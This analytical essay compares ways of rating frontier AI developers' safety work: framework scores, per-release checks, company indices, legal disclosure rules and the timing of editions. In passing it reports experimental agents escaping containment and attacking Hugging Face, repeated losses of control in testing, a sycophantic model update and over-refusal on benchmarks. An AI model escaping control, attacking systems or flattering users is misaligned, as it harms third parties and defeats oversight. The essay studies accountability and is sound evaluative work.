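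The most persuasive reason is that system cards differ so much in depth, even between two models from the same company, that assessors would struggle to score them consistently. Frameworks also differ, but less. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than catastrophes. Cohere explicitly leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them immature. Cohere's last place therefore partly reflects a different view of what a framework is for.

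Leaving out system cards also loses information about a company's habits, such as whether it documents one model thoroughly and the next barely at all. SaferAI had good grounds for giving frameworks their own score, but anyone who wants to know how a company behaves will need other evidence too.

### Promises on paper

xAI's framework committed it to sharing the results of its safety tests, and it then released Grok 4 without a system card. SaferAI's method cannot register a broken promise like this, since the wording stays the same whether or not the company keeps its word. The opposite mistake is possible too. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA score zero for internal auditing, although companies of that size almost certainly employ internal auditors. They may not use them to check AI risks, or they may just not have mentioned it.

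Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate careful companies that write little and overrate careless ones that write a lot. They reply that they chose practices which companies ought to document publicly, so a gap in the text is itself a failing. Their reply is reasonable if the purpose of a framework is to let outsiders hold a company to account. The Grok 4 case even supports their argument, since critics could accuse xAI of breaking a commitment only because it had made one in writing.

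The scoring may also reward insincerity, which is more troubling. Firm wording scores higher than hedged wording, so a company that does not intend to keep its promises can outscore one that admits its doubts. Stelling and colleagues suspect that developers of weaker models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. Fines under Senate Bill 53 could make empty promises expensive. Independent audits would be better still, and SaferAI already gives companies credit on some criteria for letting auditors in, even without a firm public commitment.

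The method also measures whether a commitment is present but barely measures its quality. A company could score well by setting a clear threshold for dangerous abilities, even if a model would pass it only after becoming dangerous. It could also score well by promising an outside audit, then hire an auditor with no relevant expertise. SaferAI's scale obscures this limit, because a score of 90% is supposed to mean that implementation "appears complete, robust, and mature", which nobody can tell from a policy document.

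The 2024 rubric assesses quality directly through its credibility criterion, but it acknowledges that graders may disagree about such a broad question and that few people are qualified to answer it. Stelling and colleagues expect a framework that does well on their 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics too. They haven't tested this, and a framework full of badly chosen thresholds would be an exception. The two methods would work better together. SaferAI's scores could establish what a company has promised, and a panel of experts could then judge whether the promises would be enough. FLI already does something similar by giving its reviewers SaferAI's indicators.

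### Anthropic's two frameworks

Raters must also decide which document to rate. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because they considered it more comprehensive.

That choice gives Anthropic credit for its fullest set of promises, but it weakens the argument that frameworks are worth rating because the law now gives them force. Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its "voluntary framework", while the other document's name suggests that Anthropic wrote it to satisfy regulators. If so, breaching the compliance framework could lead to a fine, while breaching the Responsible Scaling Policy might bring only bad publicity. Anthropic's leading score of 34% would then be a rating of the promises it could more easily abandon.

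Scoring only the compliance framework would give companies no credit for promising more than the law requires, and they might stop doing so. If a rater instead took the better answer from either document on each criterion, a company could get full marks by putting its strong commitments in the voluntary document and keeping the enforceable one vague. It would be better to score the two separately and publish both results, noting which document a regulator can enforce. The gap between the scores would show readers how much of its safety policy a company is willing to make enforceable by fines.

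## The case for rating each model release

OpenAI also has two frameworks. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported the model's risks under one framework and published none of the risk ratings it had said it would assign under the other. Nobody could have learned this from the frameworks alone, because a framework describes what a developer will do with its next model, and outsiders can check whether it did so only after that model is released.

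Release ratings also cover the specific models people use. A hospital that wants software to summarise patient notes buys access to a particular model, and the developer's overall C+ is little help if that model was released with half its tests unfinished. A company with sensible policies may still rush a launch because a rival has just announced something. The rushed launch might barely change the company's grade, but it would largely determine the grade for that release. Prompt ratings matter most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall the weights if raters find a problem months later.

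### What a rater would check

The easiest check is to compare a model's launch date with the date of its model card. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in late August, about six weeks later. During those weeks anyone could use the model, but outsiders could not see what xAI had tested it for. A rater who first looked in September would have found the card and perhaps missed the delay, so someone has to look on the day of the launch.

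Next, the rater lists the dangerous abilities that the developer tested for and compares them with the ones in its framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for example, gives verdicts on biology, hacking and AI self-improvement, so the rater can easily spot a missing subject.

It is harder to judge elicitation, the work that testers do to draw out everything a model can do. A model may fail a hacking test because it can't hack, or because the testers gave it poor tools and a single attempt. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, a tester who allows one attempt will report a score of about 10%. An attacker who makes ten attempts will succeed at least once about 65% of the time:

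1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The card should state how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether the testers removed its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

Finally, the rater asks whether the developer's conclusion follows from its results. Suppose Halyard's new model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, and Halyard concludes that the model could not help anyone make a weapon. The 60% means little until Halyard explains what score would have worried it, preferably one it chose before running the test. If trained virologists average 40%, the result looks alarming.

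AI Safety Claims focused on this last check, and the companies did badly on it. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their results, which often seemed strong, indicated safety. The problem was worst for biological weapons and hacking. OpenAI reported that several biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. To assess that claim, a reader would need to know where the threshold was and how OpenAI could tell that its models had not crossed it, but according to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, OpenAI gave no justification.

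Stein-Perlman also concluded that the companies underestimated their models' abilities because they elicited too little from them, and that they disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how large the underestimate was. This second finding is harder to confirm. Anyone can see whether a card contains an explanation, but showing that testers missed an ability requires getting the model to display it.

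The companies' argument changed within about three months. Stein-Perlman reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all conceded that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, meaning that they could substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons. The companies now argued that their models were safe because filters block dangerous answers and security keeps extremists from stealing the weights.

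A release-level rater therefore has to judge safeguards as well as tests. Filters are well suited to rating by release, since they come with a particular release and outsiders can try to get past them. Security is less suited to it because the same servers and staff probably protect several of a company's models, so a rater assessing the security of one release ends up assessing the company.

### Testing the product with AILuminate

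MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tests the product itself instead of relying on the card. Its AILuminate benchmark, described in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, sends prompts to a chat system and records the replies. Other AI models then flag the replies that violate a written standard. The prompts cover twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons and bad medical or legal advice. The system gets a grade for each hazard and an overall grade.

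Most of the grades depend on how the system compares with a reference system. The right-hand column below uses a hypothetical reference system that gives violating replies to 2% of the prompts.

| Grade | Rule | Violating replies in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | Above 3%, up to 6% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
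| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | Below 1% |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% violating replies, whatever the reference rate | Below 0.1% |

According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the reference comes from the best-performing public open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Models of that size are small by current standards, so "Good" means roughly as safe as the safest small open models, though a buyer could easily take it to mean more.

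AILuminate's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on what a developer chooses to write. A tester can run it on a system with no card and rerun it after an update. It also grades the whole system, so the same model could get different grades with and without a filter.

But AILuminate measures whether a system gives harmful answers, not whether it could. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen but reliably refused would do well, and its grade would not reflect the danger if someone stole the weights and trained the refusals away. MLCommons also limited version 1.0 to English and left out hazards that need a long context or repeated interaction. A test built on short exchanges is a poor guide to how an agent behaves when it works alone for hours. AILuminate and AI Safety Claims cover different dangers, so a rater of releases would want both.

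### What the law requires for each model

Senate Bill 53 makes some of these checks a matter of law. Before or at the moment a developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report. A system card can serve as the report. Every frontier developer has to include basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise:

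- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their own framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- what else they did to follow the framework for this model

A gap like the one after Grok 4's launch would probably now be illegal in California under a law that took effect in January 2026. The law came too late to apply to that case.

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, demands more from developers but requires less to be made public. A developer that signs its safety chapter must write a report on each model that poses systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The report must justify the decision that the risks are acceptable, the step Stein-Perlman found missing from system cards. The developer must send the report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model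 reaches the European market, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report first. It must generally send updates on its most capable models at least every six months. It has to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so an outside rater may never see the justification.

Stein-Perlman doubted in 2025 that test reports would be much use even to governments. California's Senate Bill 53 gives them at least one use, because a prosecutor can now compare a report with the framework it was supposed to follow. The state's Attorney General enforces the law (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025), so a watchdog that finds a discrepancy can do little more than publicise it. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's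 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

### Two complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has publicised several such cases. In February 2026 it complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project says that this rating committed OpenAI to extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

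OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had found no such autonomy in this model. But *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, whose founder is one of FLI's reviewers, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

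OpenAI may well be right about the model, but its handling of the rule is harder to defend because it published its clarification in the system card that accompanied the release. A developer that decides what its promise means on launch day can make almost any release comply. A rater should judge the release by the wording that was public beforehand and, if that wording is unclear, lower the developer's rating for the lack of clarity.

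The September complaint depends much less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, as Senate Bill 53 requires. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing every new model for four risks (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and giving each risk a tier from one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra that framework's top rating, "critical", for hacking. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

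OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law, and said the newer framework explains how its existing practices line up with regulations. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but that would not obviously help its case, since the law requires a large developer to summarise the assessments it makes under its framework when it releases the model. If OpenAI never assigned them, it did not follow its framework. A court might still accept the Preparedness Framework as a substitute, though this would be difficult for loss of control if the Midas Project is right.

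SaferAI scores only the wording of a framework, so it could not have caught either problem. A company rating might eventually have included them among dozens of other facts. Someone rating each release could have found the missing tiers on launch day by comparing two public documents.

### Updates, previews and too many models

Rating each release assumes that everyone can tell when a release has happened. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT for almost a year, without changing the model's name. The update made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the change within days. A grade based on the original system card would have stayed in place throughout, although users were talking to a noticeably different model.

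People could disagree about whether such cases count as "substantially modified" under Senate Bill 53. Raters can protect themselves by attaching each grade to a dated version and repeating an inexpensive automatic test every few weeks. AILuminate would not have caught the flattery, because it doesn't test for that, but it might reveal that a developer had loosened a filter. A large change in the score could trigger a new assessment.

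Previews create a similar difficulty. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and the full model in July. If a rater counted only the July release, developers could avoid scrutiny by calling every model a preview. The sensible release date is the first day people outside the company can use the model.

The number of releases is a more practical worry. Those two releases and GPT-6 Astra came out between June and early September, or about one a month. If all nine developers in FLI's index released models at that rate, a rater would have to assess about 108 a year. If the rater used as many criteria for each release as Stelling and colleagues apply to a framework, that would take about 7,000 scores, compared with the 780 they gave to twelve companies. Most developers probably release less often, but AI Safety Claims was already one model behind on the day it opened, and even a third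 as many releases would have overwhelmed it.

Raters could check every release for a card and any results the developer had promised, but read the card in full only when the model is clearly more capable than the developer's previous ones. Combining the resulting scores into a grade for the company is a separate problem.

### Models that never reach the public

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The claims named on the complaint's first page rest on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, not on Senate Bill 53.

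Someone rating releases would have had nothing to grade, because these were experimental models being tested. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards during experiments, although it includes them in its public models. If so, even a perfect grade for the public version would be little evidence about the one that escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations have not yet been tested in court, but OpenAI itself had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

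This objection is much more serious than the others. Senate Bill 53 only partly addresses it. The bill requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public can't read those summaries.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the best available reply. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release but has also committed to a Risk Report every three to six months. As GovAI explains, these reports cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal model it decides could pose significant extra risk. They also assess the company's overall risk and give its reasons for going ahead.

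The August 2026 report covers a model known only as Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release. Staff nevertheless use it "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An unreleased model gets no release-day system card, so outsiders might otherwise have learned nothing about it. In the August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

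A company that assesses itself may be lenient, and METR's reviews suggest that Anthropic sometimes was. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but largely because of evidence that arrived later, including its own tests of the model. Stein-Perlman also found conclusions in system cards that may be true but don't follow from the results.

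METR's reviews of the August report differed in how much the reviewers could see. For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on far more internal data. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

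Anthropic publicly acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but "not yet" a doubling. In the private version of its report, it called an overall speed-up of more than two times plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In a later analysis of benchmark scores, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Given that uncertainty, "not yet" was too confident, and readers of the public report had no way of knowing that.

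Internal models also affect estimates of how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. That argument fails once the internal models are included. A rater who sees only releases could therefore misjudge how quickly the danger is growing, in addition to missing particular models.

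The Risk Reports also have limits. Anthropic decides which internal models are risky enough to include, and the August report described the situation as of 15 July, a month before it was published. Its length, 186 pages by Mowshowitz's count in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds to the burden on raters. Even the November review requires readers to take a good deal on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, the evaluators state that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

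Raters should also be careful about how they use companies' disclosures. KQED notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, but others may have had them too. Marking companies down for every incident they admit would penalise these two and favour any company that kept its incidents quiet.

Treating the start of internal use as its own release would be fairer. METR already places Anthropic's unreleased models on a timeline by the date most employees could use them. If every developer published that date and a short card, raters could apply the same checks they apply to public models, starting with whether the card was on time.

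## Whether the choice of unit changes the verdict

If a company's framework, releases and wider conduct always deserved the same grade, raters could pick whichever was easiest to assess. Comparing several published ratings of the same companies gives a rough check on this. The ratings mostly agree about the strongest companies, but the grades of the companies below them depend heavily on what the rater looks at. The check is weakest for releases, because AI Safety Claims is inactive and most of the evidence comes from the parts of company ratings that concern a single model.

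### Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI gave Meta's framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%. AI Lab Watch (2025), which rated whole companies, gave Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5% as of 13 July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) also rated Google DeepMind higher, with 1.76 on its grade-point scale to Meta's 1.06. Both editions since then have also put Google DeepMind ahead.

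AI Lab Watch published its weights, so anyone can work out where its 16-point gap came from.

| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Preventing scheming by models | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
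| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |

Nearly half of the gap comes from risk assessment, which covers whether companies test their models for danger, and almost a quarter comes from safety research. A framework can include a commitment to test but doesn't contain the results, and SaferAI gives no credit for research papers. So about 70% of the gap comes from the choice of unit, because it concerns work that a rating of frameworks deliberately leaves out.

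Stelling and colleagues give a similar explanation for the reversal. Meta's framework commits the company more explicitly to working out how its models could cause harm and to monitoring them after release, while Google DeepMind's uses looser phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They think the ratings complement each other because they measure different things.

But the unit can't be the whole explanation, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also grades frameworks separately, and its reviewers still disagreed with SaferAI. In the December 2025 edition, FLI gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+. The report credits Meta with the only outcome-based thresholds but says its trigger for safeguards is set too high. SaferAI rewards a company for having a clear threshold and barely considers whether that threshold is set at the right level. Both raters were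 judging frameworks, so this part of the disagreement comes from the criteria and perhaps from the graders.

Meta's one-point lead, 21 to 20, also depends on how SaferAI weights its four dimensions. Google DeepMind scores higher on risk treatment, which covers safeguards, and Meta scores higher on the other three. If SaferAI raised the weight of risk treatment from 25% to 35% and reduced the others equally, Google DeepMind would lead. The two frameworks are therefore about equally good by SaferAI's standard, whereas the two companies were far apart by AI Lab Watch's.

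### Five companies in five rankings

Only five companies appear in all of the main ratings. The table ranks only these five against one another. For the FMTI, which measures openness, it uses Wan and colleagues' order.

| Company | SaferAI | FLI, December 2025 | FLI, July 2026 | AI Lab Watch | FMTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
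| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they match exactly, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it for SaferAI and FLI's December edition, take the difference between each company's two ranks and square it. Anthropic and OpenAI have no difference, Google DeepMind and xAI each differ by one place, and Meta differs by two. The squares add up to 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. With n companies, the formula is:

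1 − (6 × sum of squares) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.70

With only five companies, a correlation of 0.70 could arise by chance. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 agree with SaferAI's at least this well, so a random order would do so about 12% of the time. The correlation also depends heavily on one close call. In December, xAI and Meta were only 0.07 grade points apart, and swapping them would have raised the correlation to 0.90. They did swap places in the July 2026 edition, and its correlation with SaferAI's order is 0.90.

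The ratings aren't independent. FLI's framework domain follows SaferAI's indicators. For the July edition, SaferAI supplied its underlying evidence, though FLI's reviewers did all the scoring. FLI also uses AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. This sharing should make the rankings agree more than they would if each group had investigated separately.

It is therefore surprising that matching the unit doesn't improve agreement. In December, FLI graded the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C+ and those of Meta and xAI D+. With ties counted as shared ranks, these grades have a correlation of 0.58 with SaferAI's scores, compared with 0.70 for FLI's overall grades. In July 2026 both figures are 0.90. With so few companies, the drop to 0.58 may mean nothing, but there is no sign at either date that raters agree more closely when they grade the same kind of document.

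Raters who grade the same unit can also disagree. AI Lab Watch and FLI both rate companies, but in July 2025 AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind above OpenAI, by 21% to 17%, while FLI ranked OpenAI higher that month and in both editions since. Most of Google DeepMind's lead on AI Lab Watch came from safety research and from planning, where OpenAI scored zero. A rater who gave those subjects less weight could easily have reversed the order.

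### One panel, different evidence

FLI's six domain grades allow a better test because the same panel graded all nine companies on evidence with the same cutoff, though the graders vary a little between domains because not every reviewer graded every one. The safety frameworks domain is closest to rating documents, risk assessment to rating releases, and governance to rating companies. The current harms domain combines model behaviour with the company's incident record. An equals sign marks a tie between printed grades.

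| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | =1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | =1 | =2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | =1 | =2 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 4 | =6 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 5 | =6 | =6 | =4 | =6 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | =6 | =6 | =4 | 5 |
| xAI | 7 | 5 | 5 | =8 | =6 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | =8 | =6 | =6 | =6 |
| Mistral | 9 | =8 | =6 | =8 | =6 |

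The top three companies are the same in every domain. Below them, the ranking depends heavily on the domain. xAI is fifth for both its framework and risk assessment, but ties for last on current harms and comes seventh overall. Without the current harms domain, the printed grades would put it fifth overall. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud beat Meta on current harms, although Meta is well ahead of them on frameworks and risk assessment.

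Across all nine companies, framework grades have a correlation of 0.95 with risk assessment grades and 0.74 with current harms grades. The 0.74 depends almost entirely on the top three companies. Among the other six, the correlation is 0.06, so readers can infer practically nothing about the harm these companies' products do from the quality of their frameworks.

The benchmarks that FLI gave its reviewers show an even sharper split. AIR-Bench, a Stanford benchmark, has 5,694 tests of whether a model refuses requests that it should refuse. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored highest with 0.94, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 0.93 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 with 0.86. Alibaba's Qwen model scored highest on HELM Safety, a separate Stanford collection of five tests. Yet Z.ai and Alibaba both received an F for risk assessment because they publish almost nothing about testing their models for dangerous abilities.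 Z.ai would therefore rank near the top if rated only on its model's refusals, but near the bottom if rated on its safety documents.

Z.ai's lead is less impressive than it looks, because its model GLM 5.1 may do well on AIR-Bench partly by refusing too much. GLM 5.1 had the lowest score of the eight models tested on XSTest, which checks whether a model balances helpfulness with harmlessness. Meta's lower grade for current harms is based on its record as a company rather than on benchmarks.

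Even in FLI's framework domain, grades depend on more than frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published one, but each received a D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. FLI explains that reviewers gave some credit for signing safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has a framework, received a D, one step above a D-.

These differences between domains can't be due to the unit alone, since the questions change with it. A cleaner test would be to ask the same question at every level. For outside testing, a rater could check whether the company promises it in its framework, whether the latest model underwent it before release, and whether the company allows it for models that only staff use. If the answers differed, the unit would be the only possible cause.

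### Turning several releases into one score

A rater who grades releases but wants to rank companies needs a rule for combining the grades, and the choice of rule alone can decide the ranking. Suppose Halyard, the invented developer, has three models in use. Its chat model scores 80 and accounts for 90% of use, its coding model scores 70 and accounts for 8%, and its newest model, an agent for laboratory research, scores 20 and accounts for 2%. A rival developer has three models that all score 60.

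| Roll-up rule | Halyard | Rival | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all releases | 57 | 60 | Rival |
| Latest release | 20 | 60 | Rival |
| Lowest score | 20 | 60 | Rival |
| Weighted by use | 78 | 60 | Halyard |

The last score for Halyard is 0.90 × 80 + 0.08 × 70 + 0.02 × 20 = 78.

Weighting scores by use makes sense for harms that grow with the number of conversations, such as bad medical advice. It makes much less sense for biological weapons, because one dangerous user of the laboratory agent could be enough to cause the harm. For a risk like that, the lowest score is the most informative. But relying on the lowest score gives a company with twenty models more chances to do badly than a company with two, even if it takes the same care over each.

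A developer can easily manipulate its mean and latest score. If Halyard released a harmless translation model that scored 90, its mean would rise to 65 and overtake the rival's. Its latest score would rise from 20 to 90, even though the laboratory agent would be as dangerous as before.

Weighting by use also requires figures that most companies do not publish. Wan and colleagues found that companies earned only 25% of the available points for disclosing usage data. Six of the thirteen companies, including Google and Meta, earned none. A rater could ask for the figures privately, but outsiders could not then check the result.

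For severe risks, raters should probably report the lowest score and name the model that received it. For everyday harms, they could give a separate score weighted by use where the data exist. Combining the two scores into one number would bring back the original problem.

### What a flagship model hides

FLI and FMTI largely avoid the issue by choosing one flagship model for each company. This saves a great deal of work and gives every company a single entry, however many models it sells. But it is still a roll-up rule that gives the flagship all the weight and ignores the company's other models.

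Someone also has to choose the flagship. For the 2025 FMTI, each of the seven participating companies chose its own in consultation with the researchers, based on the model's cost, capabilities and effect on society. The researchers chose for the other six. At Halyard these considerations could conflict, because the chat model affects far more people while the laboratory agent may be more capable. Halyard would prefer to submit the chat model, because the company would then score 80 instead of 20.

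Flagships can differ so much that comparisons between them are hard to interpret. IBM's record score of 95 was for Granite 3.3, and IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million. A company may find it easier to be open about a fairly cheap model than about one on which its whole business depends. Google's flagship, Gemini 2.5, could not earn the FMTI point for open weights, but its open-weight Gemma models would have.

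In FLI's index, judging a company by its flagship model can understate the danger of its riskiest work. For example, Anthropic experimented during training with ways to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking abilities, and the model fell well short of the restricted Mythos Preview in a test of attacking the Firefox browser. A single grade can also draw on different models from the same company. Alibaba Cloud's and Z.ai's benchmark results came from newer models than the ones listed for their risk assessments.

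xAI is the most striking example. On three of the four benchmark collections in FLI's July 2026 evidence, Grok 4.3 had the same overall score as Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on the fourth it did better. (One of the ties flatters Gemini, whose average appears to leave out a zero on a test of social bias.) A rater who relied on those results would have judged the two companies about equally safe. FLI's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C for current harms and xAI an F, and criticised xAI because people had used Grok to produce sexual images of real people, including children. Researchers estimated that it made about 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. The benchmarks test a model's answers and its behaviour as an agent, so they could not have detected a failure in image generation.

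## Fixed editions or continuous updating

The scandal over Grok's sexualised images broke around the turn of 2026, within weeks of the December edition of the AI Safety Index. xAI had a D overall in that edition and kept it until July, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lowered it to an F. A rater that updated its grades continuously could have revised xAI's in January. FLI could also have kept its two editions a year and re-rated xAI separately as soon as the facts were clear.

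### The case for fixed dates

People mostly use these ratings to compare companies, and comparisons are fairest when the rater looks at every company at the same time. If a rater re-scores xAI in January and Meta in May, a reader who compares them in June can't tell how much of the gap in scores comes from differences between the companies and how much from the four months between reviews. In a fixed edition, the same reviewers also see all the companies together, which makes it easier to apply one standard.

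Fixed dates also protect the rater from suspicion. A rater who can re-rate a company at any time can choose its worst week, or wait until a friendly company has fixed a problem. A published calendar removes that choice. It also makes a company's failure to respond more informative. FLI sent all nine companies the same survey on the same day, so anyone could see that xAI had stopped answering.

Finally, companies get a proper chance to reply. This matters more than it sounds, because the replies can change the scores a great deal.

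### A year's work for one edition

The 2025 edition of the FMTI took Wan and colleagues a year to produce.

| Stage | Months in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Design the indicators | January to March |
| Get outside reviews of the indicators | March to April |
| Invite 23 companies to take part | Late April |
| Prepare a report on each of 13 companies | May to June |
| Score the reports | July to August |
| Hear the companies' responses | August to September |
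| Settle the scores, write the paper and publish | September to December |

Two members of the team independently scored every company on every indicator, producing 1,300 pairs of scores. They disagreed on 138 pairs, about 10.6%, and discussed each one until they agreed. In both earlier editions, the disagreement rate was nearly 15%.

Scoring everything only once would save time but let more mistakes through. If one scorer was right and the other wrong in each of the 138 disagreements, a single scorer would have made about 69 of those mistakes, or roughly five per company. Some would have cancelled out, but seven companies in the middle of the index are within about 20 points of one another, so a few mistakes could easily have changed their order.

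Next, the team sent each company its draft scores and allowed a week for an initial response. Many companies followed up with long email exchanges and video calls. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19. Without this stage, the final average would have been about 31 instead of 40.69.

Some of the extra points came from the team correcting mistakes, and others came from companies disclosing more, which is a real improvement on an index of openness. A rater of safety should be more cautious about companies' replies, because a company can email a reassuring claim that no outsider can check. Companies also have no reason to point out a score that is too generous, so their replies mostly correct scores that are too low.

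Later editions take less work if the rater keeps its questions. The second FMTI appeared seven months after the first and used the same 100 indicators. In 2025 the FMTI team spent about four months designing and reviewing new indicators before it approached any company. FLI, which kept nearly all its indicators, took about three months from choosing companies to publishing its Summer 2026 report. FLI's reviewers also make far fewer judgements than FMTI's. Seven people grading nine companies in six domains would produce at most 378 letter grades, though FLI's staff first have to assemble the evidence.

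Companies do some of the work as well. Those that took part in the 2025 FMTI had four weeks to write a report covering all 100 indicators, with up to two more on request. Fourteen companies had submitted reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025, and one that declined said its team was too busy. A rater that asked for such a report every three months would probably get it from even fewer companies.

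### The case for continuous updating

Readers usually consult a grade some time after it is published. A hospital that is about to sign a contract for a model in November needs to know how the developer behaves at that point, including whether it has dropped a promise since the summer. Even a perfectly fair comparison of the industry in June is little help with that.

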